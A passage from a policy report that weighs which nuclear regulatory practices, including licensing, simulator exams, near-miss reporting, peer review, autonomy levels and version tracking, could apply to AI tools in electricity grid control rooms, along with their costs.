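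If anything, speed makes advance review more important, because nobody will be able to correct the tool later. Many of Spain's wind and solar plants followed a rule that fixed the ratio of their reactive power to their output. If a group of plants absorbs 20 units of reactive power for every 100 megawatts it produces, a 500-megawatt drop in output means it absorbs 100 units less. The voltage then rises when the grid may need the plants to hold it down. Large renewable plants did cut their output by about 500 megawatts in the minute before the first disconnection. A reviewer who was asked the right question could have found this problem by hand, though one who tested a single plant alone might well have missed it.

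The other claim, that a person can't meaningfully approve each action, is often true. If Spain had had an AI tool for voltage control, and it had recommended connecting more shunt reactors at 12:32:20, the operator would have had 37 seconds before the Granada transformer disconnected. The shortest diagnosis time in the 1994 edition of the US nuclear standard is five minutes. Approving the recommendation within ten seconds might have saved the grid, but the operator would have had to trust the tool, because checking the recommendation first would probably have taken too long.

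An overload with a 30-minute limit does leave time for supervision. If a switching tool finds a plan in 50 seconds, the operator still has most of the 30 minutes to compare it with a simulation, call a neighboring grid operator and reject the plan if necessary. The tool's speed is then an advantage, provided operators use some of the time it saves to check the plan.

The NRC's treatment of Salem suggests a workable test. A utility that wanted to count human approval as a safeguard would have to measure, in realistic trials, how long its operators need to spot a bad recommendation. If they need four minutes and have only one, the regulator should treat the tool as active control, regardless of how it is labeled. The trials would have to include difficult cases, which the Salem trials left out.

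### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

NERC holds that the system operator should have the final say over an AI tool's recommendations, but it has also warned that operators may approve them out of habit. These statements are in tension, because the final say protects the grid only if operators sometimes reject a recommendation.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although accurate instruments in front of them contradicted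 it.

Professionals make the same mistake as students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. Every pilot who received a false warning of an engine fire ended up shutting down the engine, even though the other indicators were normal. Most later remembered supporting signs that hadn't been there.

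In a more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) had 44 doctors in Pakistan work through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group's diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's, after adjustment (95% confidence interval 7 to 21). All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to judge its output critically. This suggests that a licensing course may not prevent automation bias, although doctors working on written cases aren't much like a shift crew monitoring live data.

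Process control is a closer comparison. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. They checked too little of the available information before accepting its diagnoses, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked the least. Participants who had seen the aid fail a few times during training checked more, but still not everything they should have.

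Some evidence from real operators is more encouraging. Laboratory studies have found that more automation helps with routine work but leaves people worse at coping when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for this pattern among licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator and didn't find it. Crews with long training and colleagues to consult may be better protected than a student working alone in a laboratory study.

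Few comparable experiments have tested system operators who use machine learning, so it's hard to say how often they would accept bad advice. Some may instead be too suspicious. Cassiadoro and colleagues, who have decades of experience with control rooms, describe the staff as traditionally hesitant to accept new tools. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from a Norwegian research program on people and nuclear technology, Bye (2026) points out that users can trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right.

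Suppose a tool gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 uses and operators follow 65% of it, as the students did. A dangerous action gets through about once in 1,540 uses, so the human check removes about a third of the risk. A software check that missed 1% of bad plans would let one through in 100,000 uses. Real operators would probably do better than the students, but they would have to catch 99 out of 100 bad plans to match the software.

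Operators who only watch may also gradually lose track of the system. Bye asks whether people can still step in after a long period of monitoring without acting, and whether a generation that has never done the work by hand would know how, but has no data on either question. Cassiadoro and colleagues warn that repetitive tasks can bore operators into mistakes, and approving hundreds of sensible recommendations from a tool is very repetitive.

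### Limits, fallbacks and practice

If human approval is a weak safeguard, a utility can restrict what the tool can do before turning it on. Bye calls this confinement and gives the example of a machine learning controller that regulates the liquid level in a tank. Because the controller has limited inputs and outputs, engineers can test it for that one job. A voltage tool could similarly be allowed to switch only certain shunt reactors, a few at a time. The limit takes no time to apply and works equally well at any hour.

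The weakness of a limit is that people have to set it at the right level. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, but some power plants had to stay connected only up to that same level. Some disconnected at lower voltages because their protection settings didn't follow the rules. An AI tool that kept the voltage below 435 kilovolts would have obeyed a limit that left almost no margin. Whoever approves a tool's limits therefore has to look at the equipment around it.

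Automatic fallback deals with failures of the tool itself. In Bye's version, the safety claim rests on a separate conventional system, so the plant stays safe even if the AI fails. This is harder to arrange on the grid than in a reactor. Shutting down a reactor usually makes it safe, as long as cooling continues, but shutting down the grid is the accident everyone is trying to avoid. A switching tool can simply stop making recommendations, but a tool that continuously controls voltage needs an older controller ready to take over within seconds. Utilities would have to keep maintaining that controller after they had stopped using it every day.

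Manual control works as a fallback only when the operator has enough time and knows about the failure. Cassiadoro and colleagues list it as something operators need before they will accept a tool, and it makes sense for maintenance planning or a slow overload. It would not have helped in the last minute before the blackout in Spain. In Ohio, the operators had time and could have phoned substations for readings, but nobody had told them that their alarms had failed.

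Practice without the tool keeps operators able to take over manually. According to Cassiadoro and colleagues, some important tasks come up so rarely that an operator may never perform them in a whole career, yet must remain able to. A good tool would leave operators with more such tasks. Regular shifts or simulator sessions without it would show whether the crew could still manage and how long they took. A regulator would need the same timing data for the test described above.

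Bye suggests, as a wild idea, that a language model could give operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them alert. This would be reckless on a live network because operators would follow some of the bad advice. In a simulator, it would be close to what Bahner and colleagues did, and a supervisor could count how many bad recommendations each crew caught.

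## What would it cost, and would it slow useful tools?

Simulator sessions take operators off shift, so a utility has to pay both them and the people who cover for them. If a regulator reviewed every new version of a tool, the utility would also have to pay for the review and wait for the result. In nuclear power, the costs of review can be very high. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that NuScale Power, a developer of small reactors, spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labor on its application to certify one design.

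A utility facing even a small part of that bill might keep its old software instead. That has risks too, since the alarm program that failed in Ohio in 2003 was ordinary software. The objection is therefore partly about safety, because operators have to keep using a worse tool while they wait for a good one to be approved.

### Training and review fees

Training for a reactor operator's license takes 18 months at Southern Nuclear, which runs plants in the southeastern United States. Southern Nuclear's *National Safety Month* (2021) describes a course that combines classroom work with job performance and simulator training. *Developing and Implementing a 12 Month Nuclear Initial License Operator Training Program* is about a shorter program that takes a year.

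Assuming a trainee costs $200,000 a year in pay, benefits and instruction, the 18-month course costs $300,000 per person. If one in ten trainees never passed the final exam, the utility would spend about $333,000 for each operator who did.

The NRC charges for its work by the hour. By law, it must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from certain excluded activities. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) raised the standard rate from $318 to $337 an hour, mainly because resignations had left fewer staff to spread the agency's costs across. More than half of the rate pays for management and other support rather than the salaries and benefits of the staff who do the reviews. Each operating reactor also pays an annual fee of about $5.6 million.

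### New digital controls at Limerick

The Limerick plant in Pennsylvania has two reactors that started up in 1986 and 1990. Its owner, Constellation, wanted one digital protection system to replace several analog safety systems, including those that shut down the reactor and start emergency cooling. A second digital system of a different kind would duplicate some of the first system's functions, so that a single fault would be less likely to disable both.

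Nuclear News' *NRC OKs I&C upgrade for Limerick* reports that the Department of Energy agreed in October 2021 to contribute $50 million to the upgrade. Constellation sent the NRC its application on September 26, 2022. NRC staff held a public meeting that November to go over information they considered missing, then accepted the application for review on December 9.

A year after applying, Constellation had to replace the whole application because it had mistakenly put proprietary information in the public parts, though the rest of the content was largely the same. The company also sent 30 supplements, the last in October 2025, but none between the end of June 2024 and February 2025. The NRC approved the change on January 2, 2026, according to its letter *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026).

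The process had taken just over 39 months, and the new system still wasn't running. Constellation must finish testing critical hardware against earthquakes, environmental conditions and electromagnetic interference before it restarts the first unit with the new system. The company plans to install the equipment in phases, while the reactors are down for refueling.

Constellation (2026) puts the cost of the whole project, including licensing, at $167 million. The NRC's fees would make up a tenth of that only if its staff had billed nearly 50,000 hours at the current rate, or about 33 years of one person's work. The cost of Constellation's own work on the application would be in addition to those fees.

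The delay also costs money. *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024) gives illustrative savings of more than $4 million a year from the new controls. At $4 million a year, 39 months of waiting would cost the plant $13 million, but only if it could have installed the system on the day it applied, which it almost certainly couldn't have. Schumacher, an engineer on the project, lists changes of direction, trouble with important deliverables, and the readiness of both the utility and its vendor among the difficulties. The slides don't break down the time by cause, so the 39 months can't all be attributed to the regulator.

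### Why did analog controls last so long?

Limerick is the first operating US plant to get permission for a digital retrofit on this scale, and much of the fleet still relies on analog controls, according to NRC (2026). Licensing is part of the reason. Idaho National Laboratory's *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024) says the industry and the NRC have largely removed earlier barriers, partly through a streamlined review process. But utilities still held back because they saw regulatory and financial risks in being the first to use that process for a highly critical system.

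The economics also discouraged plants from making large digital upgrades. In Schumacher's illustrative figures, the investment pays for itself in 12 to 15 years. Limerick's licenses run to 2044 and 2049, which leaves enough time to recover it, but a plant with ten years left on its license would lose money. The NRC points out that plants still made smaller, targeted digital upgrades under the flexibility the rules already gave them.

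Licensing therefore seems to explain much of the early delay but less of the recent delay. The fear of going first is probably the most relevant part for the grid. The first utility to take an AI tool through a new licensing process would discover the problems with that process at its own expense, while others could wait and learn from them. At Limerick, the federal contribution covered about 30% of the announced cost. Without similar help, grid licensing could delay even a tool that every utility wanted.

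### Training every system operator

A license to use AI tools would require some additional training for system operators. The assumptions here are that NERC has certified 6,000 operators and that each takes a 40-hour course every year. The assumed costs are $100 an hour for the operator's time, another $100 an hour to cover the shift, and $2,000 for the course itself.

6,000 × (40 × $200 + $2,000) = $60 million a year

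US customers buy roughly 4 trillion kilowatt-hours a year. If they paid for all of this training, a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours would pay about 15 cents a year.

A program as long as a reactor operator's would be much more expensive:

6,000 × $300,000 = $1.8 billion

The same household would pay about $4.50 once, not counting requalification. The larger practical problem would be replacing thousands of experienced operators for a year and a half while they trained. But this program would make little sense for people who already know how to run a grid. Much of a reactor operator's training concerns the plant, while a system operator would need to learn only what the new tool does and how it fails.

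Even the 40-hour course is hard to justify on cost alone. At $60 million a year, it would cost more than the roughly $44 million in yearly blackout losses attributed earlier to faulty AI tools, and it wouldn't prevent all of those blackouts. The doctors who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output had already taken 20 hours of AI training. Training only the operators who use the most consequential tools would be easier to defend. If there were 600 such operators, the course would cost $6 million a year.

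### Reviewing a model every month

The cost of licensing a tool depends mostly on how often it changes. Take one model that its vendor retrains every month, and an outside reviewer who spends 200 hours on each version and charges the NRC's rate:

200 × $337 = $67,400 per review

12 × $67,400 = $808,800 a year

The utility's engineers would also have to prepare the evidence. If they spent three hours for each hour of review, at $150 an hour, that would add $1.08 million and bring the total to about $1.9 million a year.

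The delay may matter more than the money. The NRC expects each member of its technical staff to do 1,481 hours of direct work a year. At that pace, one reviewer would need seven weeks for each version and would fall further behind every month. Two reviewers sharing the work would finish in three and a half weeks, shortly before the next version arrived. The control room would always be using a model nearly a month older than the newest one.

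A month is sometimes too long to wait for approval to retrain a model. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes how models get worse as conditions diverge from their training data, using the pandemic as an example. Average weekday peak demand at PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, fell by 10.4% between March and May 2020. A demand model trained on the previous year's habits would have needed quick retraining. If a rule required prior approval for that, the utility would have to keep using a model it knew was wrong or go back to an older method. This is the most persuasive argument against reviewing every version.

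The cost would also multiply if each utility retrained the tool on its own data, since reviewing the Ohio version might reveal little about the Arizona one. Reviewing a hundred local versions would take 240,000 hours a year, which would require about $81 million in fees and 162 full-time reviewers who know both power systems and machine learning. Hiring them could take a while, since Dave and colleagues report that the NRC needed an average of 148 days to fill a job in fiscal year 2023.

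The result depends heavily on the assumed 200 hours per review. A reviewer who only reran an agreed set of tests on each new version might need 20 hours, which would cut the annual fee for one model to about $81,000. Nuclear change control already exempts minor modifications from full review, so a regulator copying it wouldn't necessarily review every retrained model in full. The first review, though, would probably take far more than 200 hours.

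### What would the tool have to save?

These costs are worth paying if the tool saves more, but there is little published evidence of what grid AI saves. In an opinion article, *Utilities can use AI to solve grid backlogs*, Joseph Santamaria (2026) claims that the first utilities to use AI for planning are getting faster approvals, fewer outages and lower costs. This is weak evidence about control rooms because Santamaria heads Amazon Web Services' energy and utilities business, which sells computing services to utilities, and because grid planning isn't real-time control.

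PJM's account is more useful because it includes failures. A volunteer team there built a model to forecast net interchange, the power flowing between PJM and its neighbors. The model did exceptionally well on some connections in tests, and the team planned to put it into production. But nobody had the job of evaluating and maintaining it, so PJM ended the project.

Other projects ended because their results weren't useful or they took too much work. One model detected disruptions in electricity demand as a storm crossed the region, but its results didn't show how to respond. Another used outage tickets to predict when new transmission equipment would be switched on. Every company wrote its tickets differently, so the text needed too much preparation, and PJM left the task to people.

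Although licensing played no part in these decisions, PJM's experience partly supports the cost objection. A company that can't spare anyone to maintain a promising model won't easily find people to prepare it for 12 reviews a year. The experience also gives regulators a reason to ask about maintenance. If someone had asked at the start who would maintain the interchange model, PJM might have assigned a person to it or decided not to build it.

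Walter and colleagues describe the benefits of these tools but don't put a dollar value on them. Better forecasts let a control center hold less generation in reserve. If a megawatt of reserve costs $10 an hour, again an assumption, holding one megawatt less all year saves $87,600. To cover the $1.9 million, a tool would have to reduce reserves by about 22 megawatts. That is tiny for a grid as large as PJM's, but a small municipal utility might not have 22 megawatts of reserve.

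A switching tool could pay for its reviews by relieving congestion, which occurs when crowded lines prevent cheap power from reaching customers. If the tool let 100 megawatts of cheap generation replace generation that cost $30 more per megawatt-hour, it would save $3,000 an hour. About 630 hours, or 26 days, of these savings would cover a year's reviews. Large grid operators could probably afford even monthly reviews for a good tool, while small utilities would need to share a tool and the cost of reviewing it, or go without.

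### Nuclear regulation is getting looser

Nuclear regulation may be a poor model to copy because Congress considers it too slow. The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, requires the NRC, among other things, to license reactors more efficiently, modernize environmental reviews and charge developers of advanced reactors less (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). By the end of November 2025, the agency had completed 30 of the 36 actions it was tracking under the law. One result is a reduced rate of $154 an hour for advanced reactor applicants. At that rate, the reviews of the monthly model would cost about $370,000 a year instead of $808,800, though somebody else would have to pay the difference.

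The executive order of May 2025 went further and told the NRC to decide on any application to build and operate a new reactor within 18 months, less than half the time Limerick waited for a change to its controls. The agency has acted on part of the order. Its fee rule of June 2026 sets maximum charges for many reviews but leaves the fixed deadlines to a later rule. Another 2026 rule, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process*, loosened the requirements for hearings.

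The commissioners approved Part 53, the new rules for advanced reactors, on March 26, 2026. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* explains that developers can choose it over the older licensing rules. It took effect on April 29, according to the NRC (2026) notice. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* confirms that the final version keeps the "generally licensed" operators.

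In the October 2024 draft guidance *Operator Licensing Programs*, NRC staff expected operators' exams at Part 53 plants to be smaller than today's. Each company could design its own exam by analyzing what its operators do and which tasks matter most for safety. A specialist in measuring skills would have to confirm that the exam suited those tasks, and NRC staff would check the result.

Supporters expect these changes to get reactors built sooner. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* calls the new process a critical milestone for the next generation of reactor designs. Faster construction is still a prediction, since the rule has been in force for only about seven months.

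Guerra and Khlaaf, writing before Part 53 was final, see the loosening as dangerous. They object that the 18-month limit applies even to designs with no safety record. They also argue that the NRC is losing its independence, because a separate February 2025 order put its rulemaking under White House oversight. The Department of Energy, which wants reactors built quickly, can now authorize some of them itself under its pilot program. When developers apply for commercial licenses for those designs, the NRC will concentrate on whatever is new.

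Guerra and Khlaaf also defend the existing radiation standards, which have no equivalent on the grid, but their points about deadlines and independence apply to both. A fixed deadline works well when the applicant has submitted everything the reviewers need. If the evidence is incomplete when time runs out, the regulator must either refuse a tool that might be good or approve one it doesn't understand. A cap on fees could create similar pressure, because reviewers might hesitate to ask another difficult question if nobody will pay for the answer.

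Part 53's lighter operator licensing deserves less criticism than the 18-month limit, because a plant qualifies only if it shows that it can do without the operator's help in an accident. The 18-month limit has no such condition. A grid regulator could reasonably copy the lighter licensing, with easier terms for tools that can't do much harm, and be more careful about copying the time limit.

### Replies to the cost objection

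The most obvious reply is that only high-consequence tools need outside review. If five of the hundred models in the earlier calculation could open lines by themselves or decide whether a network was secure, reviewing only those would cost about $4 million a year and need eight reviewers. The Limerick approval is good evidence that regulators can make this distinction. The NRC let Constellation move one control system out of the safety-related category while it examined the new protection system in detail. Most current uses of AI on the grid are in forecasting and maintenance, which also favors this approach.

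The savings would shrink if utilities and regulators argued at length about which tools belonged in the high-consequence group. A tool can also move into that group without a change to its code, for example when operators start to accept its advice without checking it.

Supporters of licensing can also reply that unclear rules delay adoption as much as strict ones do. NuScale's review offers some support. According to Dave and colleagues, the rules did not clearly define a "credible" event, so the company and the NRC spent time arguing over which events the design had to handle. Utilities were also reluctant to go first with digital controls even after the NRC had streamlined its review, which suggests that uncertainty can outlast the original barriers.

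But both examples come from an industry that already had licensing, so they show the value of clear rules, not of licensing itself. NuScale also changed its design during the review, including the valves in its emergency cooling system, which forced the NRC to repeat work. A better definition wouldn't have prevented that.

Grid companies face some uncertainty even without a licensing requirement. In September 2026, New York's regulators were auditing how utilities use AI, which they said created new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). A utility that buys a tool before it knows what auditors will expect may have to change or abandon it later. And if utilities can't audit a tool's outputs themselves, as Wilden found, a published standard for records could help them as well as the regulator. The argument that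 clearer rules would help is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how many grid tools are waiting for them, and PJM's projects ended for other reasons.

The last reply is that one bad failure could set the technology back by years, so careful review now would protect innovation later. Guerra and Khlaaf make this argument about reactors, warning that unsafe shortcuts could cause irreversible public distrust of nuclear power. History partly supports them. Fallout from weapons tests turned people against radiation from any source, including power plants, and the Atomic Energy Commission had to order safety studies to restore confidence. An AI failure in another industry might likewise make customers suspicious of AI on the grid.

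Utilities kept using alarm software after its failure contributed to the 2003 blackout, although they had to follow stricter rules. A serious AI failure might also lead to stricter rules without driving the tools out of control rooms, but the public may be less forgiving of a machine that made the decision than of one that failed to sound an alarm.

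## Which nuclear practices carry over to grid AI, and which do not?

A regulator that found full nuclear oversight too expensive for the grid could still copy parts of it. Grid companies already use versions of several nuclear practices and took at least one directly from the nuclear industry. Hardly anyone has taken a public position on which practices suit grid AI, so the judgments here are the author's own unless attributed to someone else.

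### Training built from the job

Training for both reactor operators and system operators starts with a list of the tasks in the job. NERC's *PER-005-1 Reference Document* (2007), which dates from the drafting of the grid training standard, gives an example of such a task. When part of the transmission system exceeds a System Operating Limit, the operator must carry out the correct procedure and bring the loading back to normal, and an examiner can see whether the operator has done so.

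Training for an AI tool could use the same kind of task. For example, the tool could recommend a switching action based on an outdated breaker position, and the operator would have to reject it and relieve the overloaded line another way. Such a task is much easier to teach and test than a general instruction to understand AI's limitations.

Retraining a machine-learning tool can change its weaknesses while the operator's task stays the same. If retraining makes a switching tool worse in storms, operators who have practiced catching its old mistakes may not look for the new ones. Operator trainers therefore need the test results for each version. PER-005 might not prompt a new check, because a company could decide that retraining the tool leaves the task unchanged.

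The grid and nuclear power share this method and use almost identical vocabulary for it, and NERC's reference document lists sources on the systematic approach to training. This evidence doesn't establish whether either industry borrowed the method from the other, because both could have learned it elsewhere.

### Simulator exams

Nuclear crews perform in simulators for INPO's reviews as well as for the NRC's annual test, while the grid rules require no simulator exam. Apt, Lave and Morgan of Carnegie Mellon admired the nuclear approach. Their 2006 working paper, *Can the U.S. have reliable electricity?*, pointed out that INPO evaluates people and organizations as well as equipment, whereas NERC's proposed procedures for investigating blackouts covered only technical causes.

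NERC's 2024 advice on AI, which utilities don't have to follow, also supports using simulators. For AI, the simulator would have to run the same version of the tool as the control room and show the crew what the tool's errors look like. Showing those errors takes more effort if the vendor trained the model in the same simulator, because the model would then perform better there than on the real network, and the crew might trust it too much.

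If an exam presents 40 recommendations and four are bad, a crew that accepts them all gets 90% right. The examiner should therefore count separately how many bad recommendations the crew caught and how many good ones it rejected. Even these counts will probably overstate how well the crew would do at work, because people who expect one bad recommendation in ten will be more alert than people who see one in 1,000.

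Of the practices that already have a grid counterpart, this one is probably the most useful for AI. It tests the operator and the tool together, which neither a written exam nor a software benchmark can do. The main objection is the cost of taking operators off shift.

### Repeat-back communication

In three-part communication, one person gives an instruction, the listener repeats it back, and the first person confirms or corrects the repetition. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, an article by consultants to the industry, lists it among the simple habits that nuclear plants use to prevent errors.

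Three-part communication has become mandatory on the grid. NERC (2012), a white paper from the team drafting a communication standard, argued for using it in all operations on the bulk power system to improve operators' awareness and shorten their response time. A later draft of the standard met strong resistance. In comments collected in NERC (2013), one company objected that the draft amounted to "a zero tolerance standard" and that ordinary, non-emergency conversations shouldn't be subject to one. FERC (2015) nevertheless approved COM-002-4, which requires both the issuer and the recipient of an operating instruction to use three-part communication.

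There is little evidence that reading instructions back has a nuclear origin, though some people in the industry may think of it as a nuclear habit. NERC's stated purpose doesn't depend on the nuclear example, and pilots and air traffic controllers also read instructions back.

Repeat-back catches misheard instructions, but not instructions that were wrong to begin with. If an AI tool recommends opening the wrong line, the operator can read the recommendation to a field crew and the crew can repeat it accurately, so the mistake can get through even when everyone follows the procedure.

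It could still be useful where people talk or type to an AI system, as in the substation demonstration that Knuckey described. Before acting on an instruction to open line 37, the system could display the line's name, its present load and the customers it serves, then wait for confirmation. An operator who meant line 27 would have a good chance of noticing the mistake. This would take almost no effort, and the only serious objection seems to be that operators who confirm hundreds of commands may stop reading the details.

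An AI standard that treated one lost record or one skipped check as a violation would probably meet the same objection as zero tolerance did. Under such a standard, utilities might put more effort into proving compliance than into finding the tool's mistakes.

### Reports of failures and near misses

INPO sends reports of failures at one plant to all the others, and its members agree to share information even when they compete. Reliabilityweb reports that in 2006 the River Bend plant in Louisiana had trouble controlling reactivity and had to reduce power or shut down several times. An operator there contacted a manager at Exelon, a competitor, who spent a week at the plant giving advice that its staff put into practice over the following year.

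Grid companies share reports too, but they were slow to build a good system for it. *Power Play* (Apt, Lave and Morgan, Issues in Science and Technology, 2006) reported that NERC's database of failures was more than three years out of date. By 2008, transmission companies had working groups on sharing event reports and tracking contact between lines and trees, according to draft minutes in that year's NERC *Board of Trustees Meeting Agenda*.

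Reports about AI could be unusually valuable because a flaw that one utility finds in a switching tool may already be in every other customer's copy.

Many of the most useful near misses involving grid AI would go unreported under current practice. When an operator rejects a dangerous recommendation, no line opens and no customer loses power, so nothing marks the event as unusual. A near-miss system for AI would have to define such a rejection as a reportable event and save the recommendation, the data behind it and the model version. It should also cover bad recommendations that an operator accepted but that happened to do no damage.

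Some of the researchers Hatz reviewed recommend accident and near-miss reporting for AI in general. The usual objection concerns confidentiality. When FERC asked for comments on using INPO as a model, several organizations warned that companies would share less if the body collecting the reports could also punish them. A vendor would also have reason to object because a report about its model might help a competitor or a plaintiff.

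### Peer review and the Transmission Forum

Peer review is the practice with the best evidence of a nuclear origin. In September 2005, FERC asked which parts of INPO might serve as a model for the organization that would enforce the new mandatory grid standards. Most respondents said something positive about INPO, but about a third felt strongly that FERC should not have raised the idea.

Apt, Lave and Morgan wanted two organizations, one to enforce standards and another to spread good practice. They thought NERC had already adopted some of INPO's techniques when it began "readiness audits" of grid companies after the 2003 blackout. In May 2008, the chair of NERC's operating committee told the board that the industry had doubts about the audits' continued value.

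At the same meeting, Julius Pataky reported on the Transmission Owners and Operators Forum, a group of companies that became the North American Transmission Forum. According to the draft minutes, the Forum was starting its first performance review "using the INPO structure," with site visits. The review would cover operator training, operators' tools, and vegetation near lines. This is direct evidence that people in the grid industry knowingly copied a nuclear practice.

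T&D World's *Grid* (2012), by the Forum's chief executive, Tom Galloway, describes how the reviews worked by then. A team of about 20 people, mostly specialists from other members, spent a week at the host company, suggested improvements, and took the host's best ideas back to the membership. Galloway stressed that these were not audits. The Forum had grown from 16 members in 2006 to 74, which together had about 80% of the high-voltage transmission mileage in the United States and Canada. These figures are old, but they show that peer review can spread through the grid industry without a law requiring it.

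The Forum copied INPO's visits more fully than INPO's power to make companies act on the findings. INPO's teams stay for two weeks, and the chief executives of its member companies see a ranking of the best and worst performers every year. In his 2011 slides, *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, the former nuclear executive Mike Wallace describes follow-up that can reach a company's board and lead to changes of leadership. Some members resisted INPO during its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority. Apt and colleagues doubted that transmission owners would accept comparable pressure because, unlike reactor owners, they had no reason to fear that one accident would close their business.

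The Forum would still be a sensible place to begin with AI. Operators' tools were on the list for its first review, so including AI wouldn't stretch its purpose very far. A visiting team couldn't read a model's reasoning, but it could find out whether operators check the model's advice, whether anyone is responsible for maintaining the tool, and whether the fallback still works.

The team would need at least one or two people who understand machine learning, and access to the vendor. Issues in Science and Technology made the good suggestion of inviting equipment manufacturers, including software designers, into the grid's peer organization. INPO has a similar committee for its suppliers. AI vendors might refuse in order to protect their secrets. The Forum's own confidentiality has been contentious, and in 2008 it was trying to settle a disagreement about it with TAPS, which represents utilities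 that rely on other companies' transmission lines.

### A graded approach to autonomy

Peer reviewers with one week at a company and regulators with small staffs both have to choose which tools to examine. The NRC matches its requirements to a system's importance to safety. Muhlheim and colleagues explain that the NRC can also rank systems by their effect on the estimated frequency of core damage or a large release of radiation.

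The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 adds a scale of AI autonomy. The descriptions below shorten the NRC's, and the grid examples are this report's.

| Level | What the AI does in a nuclear plant | Possible grid example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: not used | Nothing | A protective relay with fixed settings |
| 1: insight | Assists people's decisions without affecting safety or control | Ranking transformers for maintenance |
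| 2: collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety or control, which a person vets and carries out | Switching advice |
| 3: operation | Makes decisions and operates equipment while a person supervises | A voltage controller that an operator can stop |
| 4: fully autonomous | Operates and adapts without relying on a person | The same controller with nobody supervising it |

The NRC calls these levels "notional" and expects that higher ones may need greater scrutiny. It left the actual requirements for later.

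The plan also distinguishes automation from autonomy. A reactor's shutdown system is automatic because it acts when a reading passes a limit that engineers have set. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. By this definition, the grid has plenty of automation at level 0. A learned controller that did a relay's job would be at level 3 or 4, even if it opened the same breaker.

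A scale of autonomy is easy to apply to the grid, but it would misclassify two kinds of tools. A tool whose advice arrives too fast for anyone to vet would be rated level 2 but belongs at level 3. A tool that only reports whether the network is secure has so little autonomy that someone might rate it level 1, even though a false report that the network is secure would be dangerous.

A grid regulator would therefore do better to base requirements on both a tool's autonomy and the harm a mistake could cause. Muhlheim and colleagues expect nuclear requirements to depend on both. They also prefer to fill gaps with guidance because new regulations would add uncertainty while the technology is developing. Utilities would probably like this, but guidance is easier to ignore, and companies would still argue about which level a tool belongs in.

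### Tracking versions and data

Nuclear plants keep records of changes to the facility for as long as they hold their licenses. An investigator can find out what equipment was in place on a given day and why the utility thought it was safe to install. Wilden found that many grid utilities can't provide the same information about their AI systems.

For ordinary software, a utility needs to record the version and settings. A machine learning tool requires more records, because two models with identical code can behave differently if they were trained on different data. The utility would have to save the trained model, identify its training data, and record the program around the model, because the surrounding program made a large difference to one model's scores in Trashchenkov's tests. It would also have to save the tool's inputs for each recommendation.

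These records usually take up little storage. If a switching tool makes 50 recommendations a day and each needs a megabyte of network data, a year of records takes up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Keeping a monthly copy of a small model would add little.

Preserving a model for investigation is harder when it is a large language model that runs on the vendor's computers. The utility may not be allowed to keep a copy, and the vendor may retire the version before an investigation starts. A contract could require the vendor to preserve old versions for a few years, or at least to tell the utility before changing them, but some vendors will refuse.

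NERC, which writes the grid's standards, recommends tracking versions and data in its 2024 advice on AI. Of the practices that would be new for AI tools, this is the easiest to defend because it costs little, doesn't delay a useful tool, and makes the other practices possible. Near-miss reports, for example, are of little use if nobody knows which model was running.

### Independent verification

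Nuclear workers use peer checks, in which a second person confirms a step before the first carries it out. For important software, people who didn't write the program test it and check its design. Both rely on the checkers being able to notice what others missed.

Grid control rooms often have two or more operators on shift, so they could also use peer checks for AI recommendations. But two operators who look at the same recommendation on the same screen may make the same mistake. They need another source of information, such as a power-flow simulation, a phone call to the substation, or readings that the AI tool doesn't use. A second AI model is a weaker check if it was trained on the same data or comes from the same vendor as the first.

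The people who test a model also need their own test cases. If the vendor supplies the cases, it may have unintentionally trained the model on very similar ones, which would make the results look too good. A utility could keep some of its historical data from the vendor and use it for testing. It would have to replace those cases from time to time, because a vendor that keeps improving its score on the same hidden test gradually learns what is in it.

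Small utilities may not have anyone qualified to do independent verification. The practice fits grid AI best where ordinary software can check each recommendation.

### Screening changes

The most interesting nuclear practice for machine learning is probably section 50.59 of Title 10, which sets out when a utility may change something without first asking the regulator. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* gives the full text.

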